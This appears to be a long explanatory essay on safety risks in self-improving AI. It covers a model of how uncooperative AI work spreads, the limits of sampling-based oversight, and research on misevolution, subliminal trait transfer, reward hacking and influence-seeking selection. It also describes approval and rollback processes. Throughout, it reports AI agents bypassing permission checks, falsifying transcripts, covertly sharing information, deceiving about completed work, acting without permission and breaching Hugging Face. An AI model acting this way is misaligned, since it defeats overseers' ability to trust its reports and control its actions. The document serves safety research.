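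The model tracks u, the uncooperative share of AI labour. Cooperative developers, whether people or AI systems, accidentally make some of the new work uncooperative, and EleutherAI estimates this "leakage" at 6.2%. Existing uncooperative work also reproduces itself, by assumption as effectively as cooperative work does. Developers then find and fix a share f of the resulting problems. If AI systems do all the work, and we ignore the work that developers throw away when they fix a problem, then:

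uncooperative share of new work = (1 − f) × [0.062 × (1 − u) + u]

EleutherAI's central estimates for the present are 5% for u and 28% for f. At these values, leakage makes 5.9% of the new work uncooperative, and existing uncooperative systems contribute another 5%. Developers fix 28% of this 10.9%, which leaves 7.8% of the new work uncooperative. That is more than the 5% in the existing work, so u rises.

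Human labour prevents that rise today. EleutherAI assumes that human labour still counts for five times as much as AI labour, so uncooperative AI systems contribute less than 1% of new work instead of 5%. The same calculation then keeps the uncooperative share, u, at about 5%. As AI systems take over this work, their existing faults contribute more to the next generation. The uncooperative share can therefore grow even if AI systems make no more mistakes than human developers and fix the same proportion of them.

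In the full model, f also changes. EleutherAI's central estimate is that developers currently notice about half of all uncooperative work, and they have fixed a little over half of what they notice. Cooperative systems help build better monitoring, but larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor, and uncooperative ones get better at evasion. With the central values, the noticed share eventually falls to about a third and f falls to about 19%. The uncooperative share levels off at around 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the start of high risk.

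On this central path, u passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour becomes as important as human labour. But the model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster improvement loop would follow the same path in fewer months. When EleutherAI drew uncertain values at random from wide ranges, u stayed below 10% in 35% of cases.

In the model, developers could keep u below 10% either by monitoring about three times as much or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixing could only bring u down to about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't noticed.

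There are good reasons not to treat 25% as a forecast. EleutherAI's 5% starting value combines an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% with a rough estimate that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. The model also treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI says is not true today but expects to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, u would end up at about 1.5%. The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that companies would not put more effort into safety as they saw problems increase. It also ignores sudden changes, such as the discovery of a new way for uncooperative behaviour to spread, which makes it too optimistic. When EleutherAI added large fluctuations of this kind, the proportion of safe cases fell from 35% to as low as 20%.

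I find the explanation of why u might rise more useful than any of these percentages. A level of care that is adequate while people do most of the work might be inadequate once AI systems do it, and the change could be hard to see. In the model, u has a 60% chance of staying below 10% if observed misbehaviour is no higher when AI labour equals human labour than it is today, and a 29% chance if it is higher. But for every safe case, there is an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the safe case's indefinitely. So a good record could not establish that a company was safe, although rising misbehaviour would be a reason to worry.

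### Oversight without reading everything

People who run large organisations read only samples of what their staff write, delegate most of the checking, and keep the power to stop a project. People could try to oversee AI systems in the same way, and the estimates of how much text they would have to read don't show that this would fail.

The Hugging Face incident gives some reason for optimism about sampling. A random 1% sample of the records would have included about 12 of the 1,200 agents, and almost certainly at least one. Agents often wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing, so a careful reader might have noticed the problem, but only if the sample included the right passages and the reader got to them within days.

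However, sampling depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Even so, agents that try to alter their own records are a bigger problem for sampling than agents that only make mistakes, because the records that reviewers check may not show what those agents did wrong.

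People would have to delegate most of the reviewing to AI monitors. Lermen estimates that the monitors would need to reduce every 10,000 pages to about one page before people could keep up. The monitors could instead raise an alarm when something looked wrong, but people would still have to deal with the alarms. Suppose again that one output in a thousand is faulty, and that a monitor catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 100,000 outputs, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If 30,000 agents each produced one output an hour, reviewers would get more than 7,000 false alarms a day. Lermen warns that false alarms make people complacent, which seems very likely when eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

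A more capable AI system could check the alarms first and pass only the serious ones to people, much as Google DeepMind has proposed. That would make the number of alarms manageable, but people would then depend on that system's judgement, and a mistake by it could affect thousands of decisions at once. Lermen doubts that a reliable enough AI overseer will be ready in time, because building one is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

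A veto is more promising in one respect, because people can stop a system before they fully understand the problem. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline on the same day as the alert. But it made the mistake of restarting the evaluations two days later, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A rule that kept the evaluations off until someone could explain the agents' behaviour might have prevented the breach. But such a rule could stop work for weeks, and the pressure to restart early would be greatest when progress was fastest and people had the least time to find out what had gone wrong.

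## How unsafe traits arise and spread from version to version

EleutherAI's model assumes that uncooperative AI systems tend to produce uncooperative successors. For that to happen, a fault has to get into a system, survive the tests that determine which changes to keep, and reach later versions. Biologists call the equivalent steps variation, selection and inheritance. This can happen even if no engineer wants it and no AI system plans it.

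### A shortcut that outlives its task

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) illustrates the process with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One agent uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other finishes its task, gets a high score and stores the workaround as a skill (reusable instructions or code). It then uses the skill in later tasks, and a model trained on records of those tasks may learn the workaround too.

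Gong and colleagues describe each round of improvement as a cycle that turns the system's current state, Sₜ, into its next state, Sₜ₊₁:

| Step | In symbols | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts in some state | Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ), which are its hardware and execution environment, its stored memories, skills and tools, and its model weights | The agent has no skill for passing permission checks |
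| An updater, Uₜ, uses this state and recent experience, Xₜ, to propose changes | The set of candidates, Dₜ | Store the workaround, or store a slower method that asks for permission |
| An evaluator, Jₜ, guides the choice of one candidate | The chosen change, Δₜ | The workaround scores higher |
| The system applies the change | Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ) | The workaround is now a skill |

The next round starts from Sₜ₊₁, so its candidates can build on the workaround. If engineers discover the skill several rounds later and delete it, the tools, training data and models that came from it may remain. They could have prevented this at the third step by having the evaluator reject any candidate that broke a permission rule, whatever its score.

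The workaround might have been harmless at first, perhaps because the agent found it in a test environment where it was allowed to change anything. When an agent condenses an experience into a general skill, it can easily drop the conditions that made the original action safe.

### Six kinds of risk

Gong and colleagues list six ways in which safety can get worse over successive updates. The categories overlap, and one bad update can belong to several. The coding agent is a hypothetical example, but their review cites experiments that bear on every category:

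| Risk | What happens | What experiments have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | The system's working priorities move away from its intended goals | Narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly | Priorities keep shifting over many updates |
| Error accumulation and amplification | Later updates build on earlier mistakes | Repeated training on model-generated data can degrade a model | The accumulated errors make the system dangerous, not just worse |
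| Experience contamination | False or hostile information enters memories or skills | False memories of having permission can lead agents to act without it | The effects spread through many generations of skills |
| Safety-property erosion | A safeguard weakens while performance improves | Ordinary further training can weaken a model's refusals | Safeguards fail over long sequences of different kinds of update |
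| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The standard for accepting changes shifts, or a fixed bias favours unsafe changes | AI judges favour answers for their style or position | The judge's blind spots grow with each round |
| Risk inheritance and propagation | Unsafe tendencies reach successors or other systems | Planted behaviours can survive later safety training | The same thing happens across branching lineages of real products |

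Most of these experiments examined a single update or systems that do not improve themselves, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't necessarily show that unsafe traits accumulate under recursive self-improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in research on systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures, which mostly measures gains in capability and less often whether safety constraints still hold. Two successors with the same flaw may not have inherited it, because both could have learned it from the same bad data.

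Gong and colleagues also distinguish five domains where a harmful change can persist or take effect. A workaround could stay in the agent's stored state, such as its memories and skills, or enter the model's weights through training. It could affect evaluation and feedback, and so change which later updates succeed. It could enter the computational substrate, for example if an AI system's repair to a chip design passed functional tests but weakened access control. The fifth domain covers changes to the improvement procedure itself and systems that adapt to one another. Storing one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, while removing the safety check on new skills affects every skill the agent stores afterwards.

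The evidence is strongest for stored state and weights. The chip repair and the agent that removes its own safety check are illustrations. However, Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which interacting agents with fixed weights learned, through repeated feedback on their tasks, to covertly pass confidential information to each other.

Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) is the closest real test of the coding-agent example. It found that self-modifying coding agents could pick up an insecure habit from corrupted tests, pass it to later versions and often keep it through further improvement on clean tests. One of the three agents studied acquired the habit only after the researchers changed its instructions, which had originally asked for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks.

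### What happened when agents improved themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for similar declines, mostly in cases without an attacker. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution", and they tested for it in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

Shao and colleagues found that training on self-generated data made every model they tested less safe. In one method, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. They followed two small models through 200 steps of this training and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout. They report that such declines occur even when the self-generated data contains nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to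 62.75%, still below its starting level.

Changes to memory had a larger effect, even though the model's weights stayed the same. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote notes on the strategies that had helped. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%. The experiment compared the notes only with no notes, so we can't tell how much of the drop in refusals came from what the notes said and how much came from simply having a lot of coding advice in the prompt.

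In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept records of its past conversations. Its behaviour stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds led to good ratings. By round 60 it behaved much less safely on the test questions. One customer's rating was enough to reinforce the new behaviour, which the agent's records then carried into later rounds.

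Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models followed these precedents against the interests of the user or the business in 72% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. This shows how readily models follow a bad precedent, but because the researchers wrote the records themselves, it is little evidence of how often agents would create one.

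In the tool experiment, eight models were given pairs of similar programming tasks. The first task was harmless, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second involved a security risk, such as opening an archive file that might overwrite system files. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In just over half of those, the saved tool was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, so only about 35% of all cases involved an agent reusing a flawed tool it had saved. We also can't tell from these figures whether agents would have done better by writing new code for the second task.

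The workflow experiment shows most clearly how selection can go wrong. An automated search ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to organise a model's coding work. It replaced a single attempt with three independent attempts, followed by a step that picked or combined the best parts. After this seemingly harmless change, the model's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured detailed, complete answers, and the most complete answer to a harmful request is usually the most harmful one. Adding a safety warning to the final step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

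These experiments used older models and fairly small loops, and an agent that refuses less often is very different from one that resists human control. But they show that ordinary optimisation for performance can weaken safety in several parts of an agent, and that simple repairs tend to restore only some of the lost safety.

### Traits that pass through training data

A company that found an unsafe trait in one model could try to keep it out of the next by filtering the training data. This may fail because of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that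 contain anything except properly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

This seems to happen because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers also moves towards the preference. In the original experiments, the preference spread only when the teacher and student started from the same model or from models that behaved alike. Successive versions of a system may well meet that condition.

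In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls, and had each of these teachers produce 30,000 number sequences. A filter kept only digits and punctuation. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained, used its sequences to train the next fresh copy, and so on. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

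They also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's towards the teachers'. By generation ten, this shift was still 58% as large as the teacher's. When the researchers removed the standing instructions that had accompanied the training examples, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet the internal shift remained on every question. A test of behaviour in those conditions would have missed the trait. The internal measurement could not easily replace such a test, however, because the researchers needed the owl-loving teachers to build it, and a company that did not know which trait to look for would have no such teachers.

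*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A company that tests a new model only for the trait it found in the old one might therefore miss what the new model has learned.

Subliminal learning also appears to be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Vo and colleagues also used LoRA, and they chose two of their three lineages because unusually many of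 the teacher's outputs passed the filter. In a fourth lineage, very few outputs passed and the trait died out. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. So the effect is real, but we don't know how often it occurs in the training of leading models.

An inherited trait would be more worrying if it grew stronger with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this happens with seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism. They trained each generation of models on text written by the previous one. When each generation restarted from the original model, the traits usually faded or stayed about the same. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait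 grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Even then, a small change in the amount of data could reverse the result, and the models that changed most tended to write nonsense.

The results were different when each generation continued training from the one before. The researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Some traits then reliably grew stronger from one generation to the next, and in some runs they reached an extreme. The experiment is a simplified imitation of a company that keeps updating one model for users who always like the latest version best, but it suggests that restarting from a clean model is a useful safeguard. Restarting could also take a lot of extra work, because the company would have to redo any good training that it discarded.

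### When cheating on tests changes other behaviour

Selection can also spread traits that nobody scores. If two traits tend to occur together, rewarding the first also favours the second. Other bad behaviour may spread this way alongside reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the METR investigators thought that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been trying to learn how to fool a scoring system.

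Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's real coding exercises also behaved badly in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, using models and training tools that anyone can inspect. They gave four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families programming exercises in which three kinds of cheating would earn full marks. Some models received instructions that described the cheats and prohibited their use. Others had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the cheats, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

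All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described how, and both Olmo models learned from the documents alone. The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. Among the models that learned from documents, the average rate of bad behaviour on unrelated tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the bad behaviour came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of cases in one training run and 39% in another that differed only in its random starting point.

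Golechha and colleagues compared the cheating models with models that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. The larger Olmo model behaved significantly worse than its comparison model. The result for the smaller one was less clear, because its comparison model had also got slightly worse. In two of the four models, the artificial documents had already increased bad behaviour before any cheating. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model became better behaved.

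An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model showed no bad behaviour on the study's main measure, but an internal feature that the researchers associated with a toxic persona became more active. The training may therefore have changed something that the behavioural test did not detect.

These results don't support the claim that a model which learns to cheat will generally turn against people. But cheating was easy to produce, and an improvement loop that selects for test scores would give it many opportunities to spread. If cheating leads to other problems only in some models, a company could find that one cheating model is otherwise harmless and wrongly expect the same of the next version.

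### When the evaluator changes too

An evaluator's faults may also change over time, because some systems use AI judges that learn from the outputs they previously approved. Suppose a judge scores confident answers slightly higher. The system learns to give more of them, and those answers become examples of good work for the next judge, which may then reward confidence even more. After several rounds, the scores could be much higher even though the answers are no more accurate. Pu and colleagues report evidence of this general pattern, in which the scores that systems used to accept updates rose while an external measure of correctness fell.

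Conversely, if a company adopted a stricter judge, an unchanged system would appear to have become less safe. The company can distinguish changes in the system from changes in the judge by also scoring each version with a fixed reference evaluator.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is most reliable, such as in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It works less well where one model has to judge another's prose or research ideas. Many safety questions also require this kind of judgement. For example, it is harder for a program to check whether an agent should have asked before changing a file than to check whether code passes its tests. An improvement loop might therefore make an agent much better at coding while its judgement about permissions stayed the same or got worse.

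### How small risks add up

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such fault over 100 updates is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Adding a check that catches nine in ten of these faults would lower the chance per update to 0.1% and the chance over 100 updates to about 10%.

That is a large improvement, but only if the number of updates stays the same. Even with the extra check, 1,000 updates would again bring a 63% chance of at least one fault. If the improvement loop ran ten times as fast, the company would need a check that missed only one fault in a hundred to be as safe over the same period.

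The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently, which is unlikely within a lineage. Suppose one lineage in ten has an evaluator with a serious blind spot, so that each update has a 10% chance of introducing a lasting fault, while the other nine lineages have no faults. The average is still 1% per update. But the chance that a randomly chosen lineage has a fault after 100 updates is now only about 10%, because all the faults are in the bad lineage, which would have about ten of them. In this case, the 63% figure greatly overstates the risk for a typical lineage and understates it for the bad one.

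The 63% estimate is too low if updates can interact dangerously. For example, an agent's new skill and its ability to send messages might each be safe alone but dangerous together. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 updates. If one pair in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous pair is about 39%, even if every update is safe by itself. Combined with the 1% risk per update, this raises the total chance of a fault from 63% to about 78%. Gong and colleagues consider it an open problem to predict which safety properties will survive such combinations.

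A fault can also make later ones more likely, for example by weakening the evaluator. If the first fault raises the chance of a fault in each later update from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one fault in 100 updates stays at 63%, but the expected number of faults rises from 1 to about 2.5. Companies that report only whether they found a problem would miss this difference.

The calculation also assumes that faults last. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, most traits faded or stayed level when each generation restarted from the original model. A company that builds its versions this way might have fewer faults at any one time than the calculation implies, but one that keeps updating the same model has less reason to expect old faults to disappear.

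These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how often updates at a real company introduce lasting faults or how strongly those faults depend on each other. Still, a good result for each update doesn't establish that the whole sequence is safe.

### Does selection favour AI systems that seek influence?

Dan Hendrycks made a much broader claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), written before *Superintelligence Strategy*. He argued that natural selection can act on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and survive or spread at different rates because of those traits, even if they have no genes and aren't alive. In his view, AI systems will meet these conditions, and they can change far faster than animals because a new generation doesn't have to grow up.

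Companies and armies compete, so they have a reason to use the best-performing AI systems and to give them more freedom when that brings an advantage. According to Hendrycks, the systems that spread will tend to be good at getting people to adopt them, acquiring resources and making themselves hard to replace. Some may succeed by deceiving people. Systems that gain influence will become more common even if nobody designs them to seek influence, just as animals with more surviving offspring become more common.

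Suppose a company tries two AI assistants. One asks for access only when it needs it and documents its work so that another system could take over. The other collects permissions and handles more and more tasks in ways that only it can follow. After a year, the first may be easy to replace and the second very expensive to replace. If many companies have the same experience, there will be more copies of the second assistant, even if the first did better work.

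One might object that AI development differs from natural selection because engineers have foresight and choose changes for reasons. They can reject a high-scoring version because they dislike how it got its score, or return to an earlier version if they make a mistake. People have also bred dogs to be gentler than wolves, so selection under human control can make a population safer. And people still control most current loops. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern systems whose results people still audit.

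This seems to me a strong objection to the idea that AI systems must evolve towards seeking influence, but it is weaker if the people choosing can't see the trait. Dog breeders who deliberately selected for flat faces also unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

The same can happen when engineers choose between versions of an AI system. Suppose 1% of candidate changes use a hidden shortcut that gives them a higher score than any honest candidate. If engineers picked a candidate at random, they would get a shortcut 1% of the time. If they generate 100 candidates and pick the one with the highest score, they get a shortcut whenever the 100 include at least one, which happens 63% of the time. If a check first removes nine in ten of the shortcuts, the figure falls to about 10%. Deliberate choice therefore reduces the selection pressure only to the extent that engineers can detect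 the trait and are willing to give up the higher score.

Being able to reverse a change helps only if people do it in time and can find everything the change affected. When OpenAI stopped the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, it missed another version and shut that one down four days later. Searching a large population of agents for every skill, data set and successor that came from one bad update would be much harder. Deciding to go back is also harder if the system has become so useful that its owner would lose a lot of money by doing so.

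The objection is weakest against Hendrycks's point about competition between companies. The engineers at one company might reject every influence-seeking change they noticed, which would make their system perform somewhat worse. If customers couldn't tell which systems were safer, they might move to a competitor that had kept such changes, and the more dangerous systems would spread even though each customer and each engineer had made a deliberate choice. This pressure would be weaker if customers could recognise safer systems and preferred them, or if every company had to follow the same rules.

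There is little direct evidence that any of this has yet made AI systems more inclined to seek influence. The experiments found insecure code, fewer refusals, needless refunds and a preference for owls. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if influence-seeking varies between systems, helps them spread and survives people's efforts to detect it. The first two conditions seem plausible for systems that work with little supervision. The third depends on how well people test each new version before it replaces the last.

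## Testing and approving each new version

Software companies usually require a second person to check a programmer's change before it goes into a product. An approval process for self-improving AI would apply the same practice to anything an AI system can pass on to later versions, including its memories and the tests used to evaluate it. No change would take effect until someone with the power to refuse it had seen evidence that it was safe.

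### From proposal to rollback

If the coding agent finds a way around a permission check and tries to save it as a skill, the controls that Gong and colleagues recommend let it propose the skill but not install it, edit the security tests or give itself new permissions. The skill goes into a separate copy of the system, where it can't affect real work. These controls stop the agent from changing its successors unnoticed, but only for the kinds of change that engineers thought to cover. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, an agent's notes to itself were enough to cut its refusals of harmful requests almost by half. A company that required approval for new skills but not for new notes would have missed this change.

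Testers then try out the copy. They need some tests that the agent has never seen, because it could otherwise learn to pass without becoming any safer. A task that offers the agent a forbidden shortcut would probably expose this skill. Other skills are safe alone but dangerous in combination, so testers also have to run each one with the rest of the system. A second AI model isn't necessarily an independent judge, because it may overlook the same faults as the agent if both learned from the same data.

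A good test result is evidence for approval, but Gong and colleagues would leave the decision to someone other than the system that proposed the change. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement loops in which a person reviews every change from those in which an automatic signal picks the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. At the volume of code Anthropic now produces, only the second seems practical. The approver then relies on a summary, probably written by an AI system, of thousands of changes. If the summary leaves out a problem, having a separate approver adds little protection.

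Each approved change needs a record of origin that links the change to the experience it came from, its test results, its approver and everything that later depends on it. The record doesn't stop a bad change, but it helps people find the effects. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. Even if nobody falsifies the records, people may be unable to tell which lesson mattered when an agent condenses ten old lessons into one new skill. Gong and colleagues also want records to distinguish descendants that passed a test from those that nobody tested, since both would otherwise appear to have no known faults.

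The company can next give the new version to a few people for limited work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Staged use works for failures that are common enough to appear in a small trial and mild enough that the company can learn from them without serious harm. It doesn't help if the harm comes before this stage, as it did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

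If a fault appears later, the company can roll back to an earlier version. That limits how long the fault stays in use but doesn't undo what the newer version has already done, such as publishing code or copying someone's data. People may also be unable to stop the faulty system. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, has cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Even after a successful rollback, the system can relearn the fault from skills or data that remain. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend that testers let the repaired system resume improving and then test it again.

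### Four units of assessment

Testers can examine a single version, a single change or a much longer history. Gong and colleagues distinguish four units of assessment, shown here with invented results for the coding agent:

| Unit | What testers examine | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| State | One version at one moment | The agent bypasses permission checks in 2% of test tasks |
| Update | The difference between one version and the next | The rate was 1.8% before the latest update |
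| Trajectory | A long sequence of updates | The rate was 1% twenty updates ago |
| Lineage | Everything that descends from a version, including models trained on its output | Of six descendants, two also bypass the checks, three don't, and nobody has tested the other |

For an update, they measure the change in risk:

Δr = r(new version) − r(old version)

Here r is measured risk, such as the share of test tasks in which the agent bypasses a permission check, whereas in the model of the improvement loop it stood for returns to research. The same reference evaluator must test both versions under the same conditions. In the table, Δr for the latest update is 2% − 1.8%, or 0.2 percentage points, and the positive value means the new version did worse. Testers should normally calculate Δr separately for each kind of harm, because a fall in privacy leaks could otherwise hide a rise in unauthorised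 actions.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra before cancelling the newer model's release in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the newer model had done worse on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it would press ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to train future models from the same base model. That is reasonable if the faults came from later training, but it means a company can reject a version and still build its successors from the same base.

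A positive Δr doesn't prove that the update caused the increase. To find out, testers can start two copies from the same version and switch off one kind of update, such as saving memories, in one of them. They can also check whether the evaluator prefers risky changes. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one candidate leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and another in 30%. A random choice would give an average of 20%, so an evaluator that always picks the second adds ten percentage points of risk. A company can make this calculation only if it keeps the candidates it rejected.

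### Twenty updates that each pass

Suppose a company rejects any update that raises measured risk by more than 0.25 percentage points. Its first version takes a harmful action in 1% of test tasks, and each of the next twenty updates raises the rate by 0.2 points. Every update passes, but the final rate is:

1% + (20 × 0.2%) = 5%

The company has accepted a fivefold increase in risk that nobody approved. If it had also capped r itself at 2%, it would have rejected the sixth update.

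A tolerance of zero would be a poor solution, because test results vary by chance. When an update makes no real difference, the new version will score worse than the old one about half the time. The company would reject about half of these harmless updates, and its engineers would soon want to ignore the rule.

Small increases are also very hard to measure. Testers would need about 43,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, but fewer than 300 to detect a rise from 1% to 5%. They can therefore detect a slow decline much more easily if they compare the newest version with one from twenty updates ago, as well as with the version just before it. They can do this only if the company has kept the old version working.

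### What a clean test can establish

Some failures are so serious that a company would want to see none at all. Suppose a version fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If we set this chance at 5%, we get the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a version completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but the result doesn't show that.

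A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a large population of agents. If 30,000 agents each produce one output an hour, they produce 720,000 a day, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 720 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need about 2.2 million clean trials. To be 95% confident that a given amount of work will produce no more than one failure on average, a company has to test about three times that amount beforehand without a failure. If one failure a year would be too many, it would need to test more than three years' worth of the population's work before approving the version.

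In practice the evidence is usually weaker than this, because the trials aren't independent. If testers run each of 30 scenarios 100 times, they have 3,000 results but may still know little about how the model behaves in any other scenario. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress.

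Trials that turn up no problems can support a decision about common, minor failures. For rare disasters, a company also needs evidence that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that developers should train their most capable models with no live internet access, and describes how teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. If they fail, that is still evidence only about the attacks those models could devise.

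### When an update changes the judge

A faulty evaluator can do much more damage than a faulty skill. Suppose a company's AI systems propose 1,000 changes a month, ten of them unsafe, and an evaluator catches nine of the ten, so one gets through each month. The systems then propose a faster evaluator that catches only six. If the company accepts it, four unsafe changes get through each month until someone notices, and the problem may not show up in the test scores because they come from the faulty evaluator. A new update procedure can cause similar trouble if it produces kinds of changes that the old tests don't cover.

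For this reason, Gong and colleagues want stricter approval for changes to evaluators and update procedures than for changes to task skills. The authority to approve these changes must stay with someone the update can't replace or overrule. An agent that proposes a new evaluator shouldn't also control the tests of that evaluator or the account that installs it. Chen and colleagues think safety concerns are greatest for systems that work without human review and also rewrite their own evaluators.

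Companies still have to revise their evaluators, since a fixed set of tests won't cover every new way of failing. They can keep the results comparable if they run the old and new evaluators on some of the same versions. In this invented example, a company introduces a new evaluator along with version 6:

| Measured risk | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Version 6 | 1.8% | 5.0% |

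Most of the difference between the old evaluator's 2.0% for version 5 and the new evaluator's 5.0% for version 6 comes from the change of evaluator, because the new evaluator gives version 5 a rate of 4.5%. Without the overlap, the company would have only the first two figures and might conclude that risk had more than doubled. If the remaining differences are too large to be due to chance, version 6 is slightly better on the old tests and slightly worse at something that only the new evaluator covers. People should look at those cases before they approve version 6.

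The new evaluator may also find a failure that was already present in earlier versions. Testers can test saved versions to find out when it began. If they don't, the company might reverse the latest update and leave the cause in place.

### Safety cases before training continues

Approvers need a way to turn all this evidence into a decision. In other industries where failures can kill people, developers often write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write them too, to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has written that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The 3/n rule suggests that ordinary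 tests alone couldn't establish a low enough limit.

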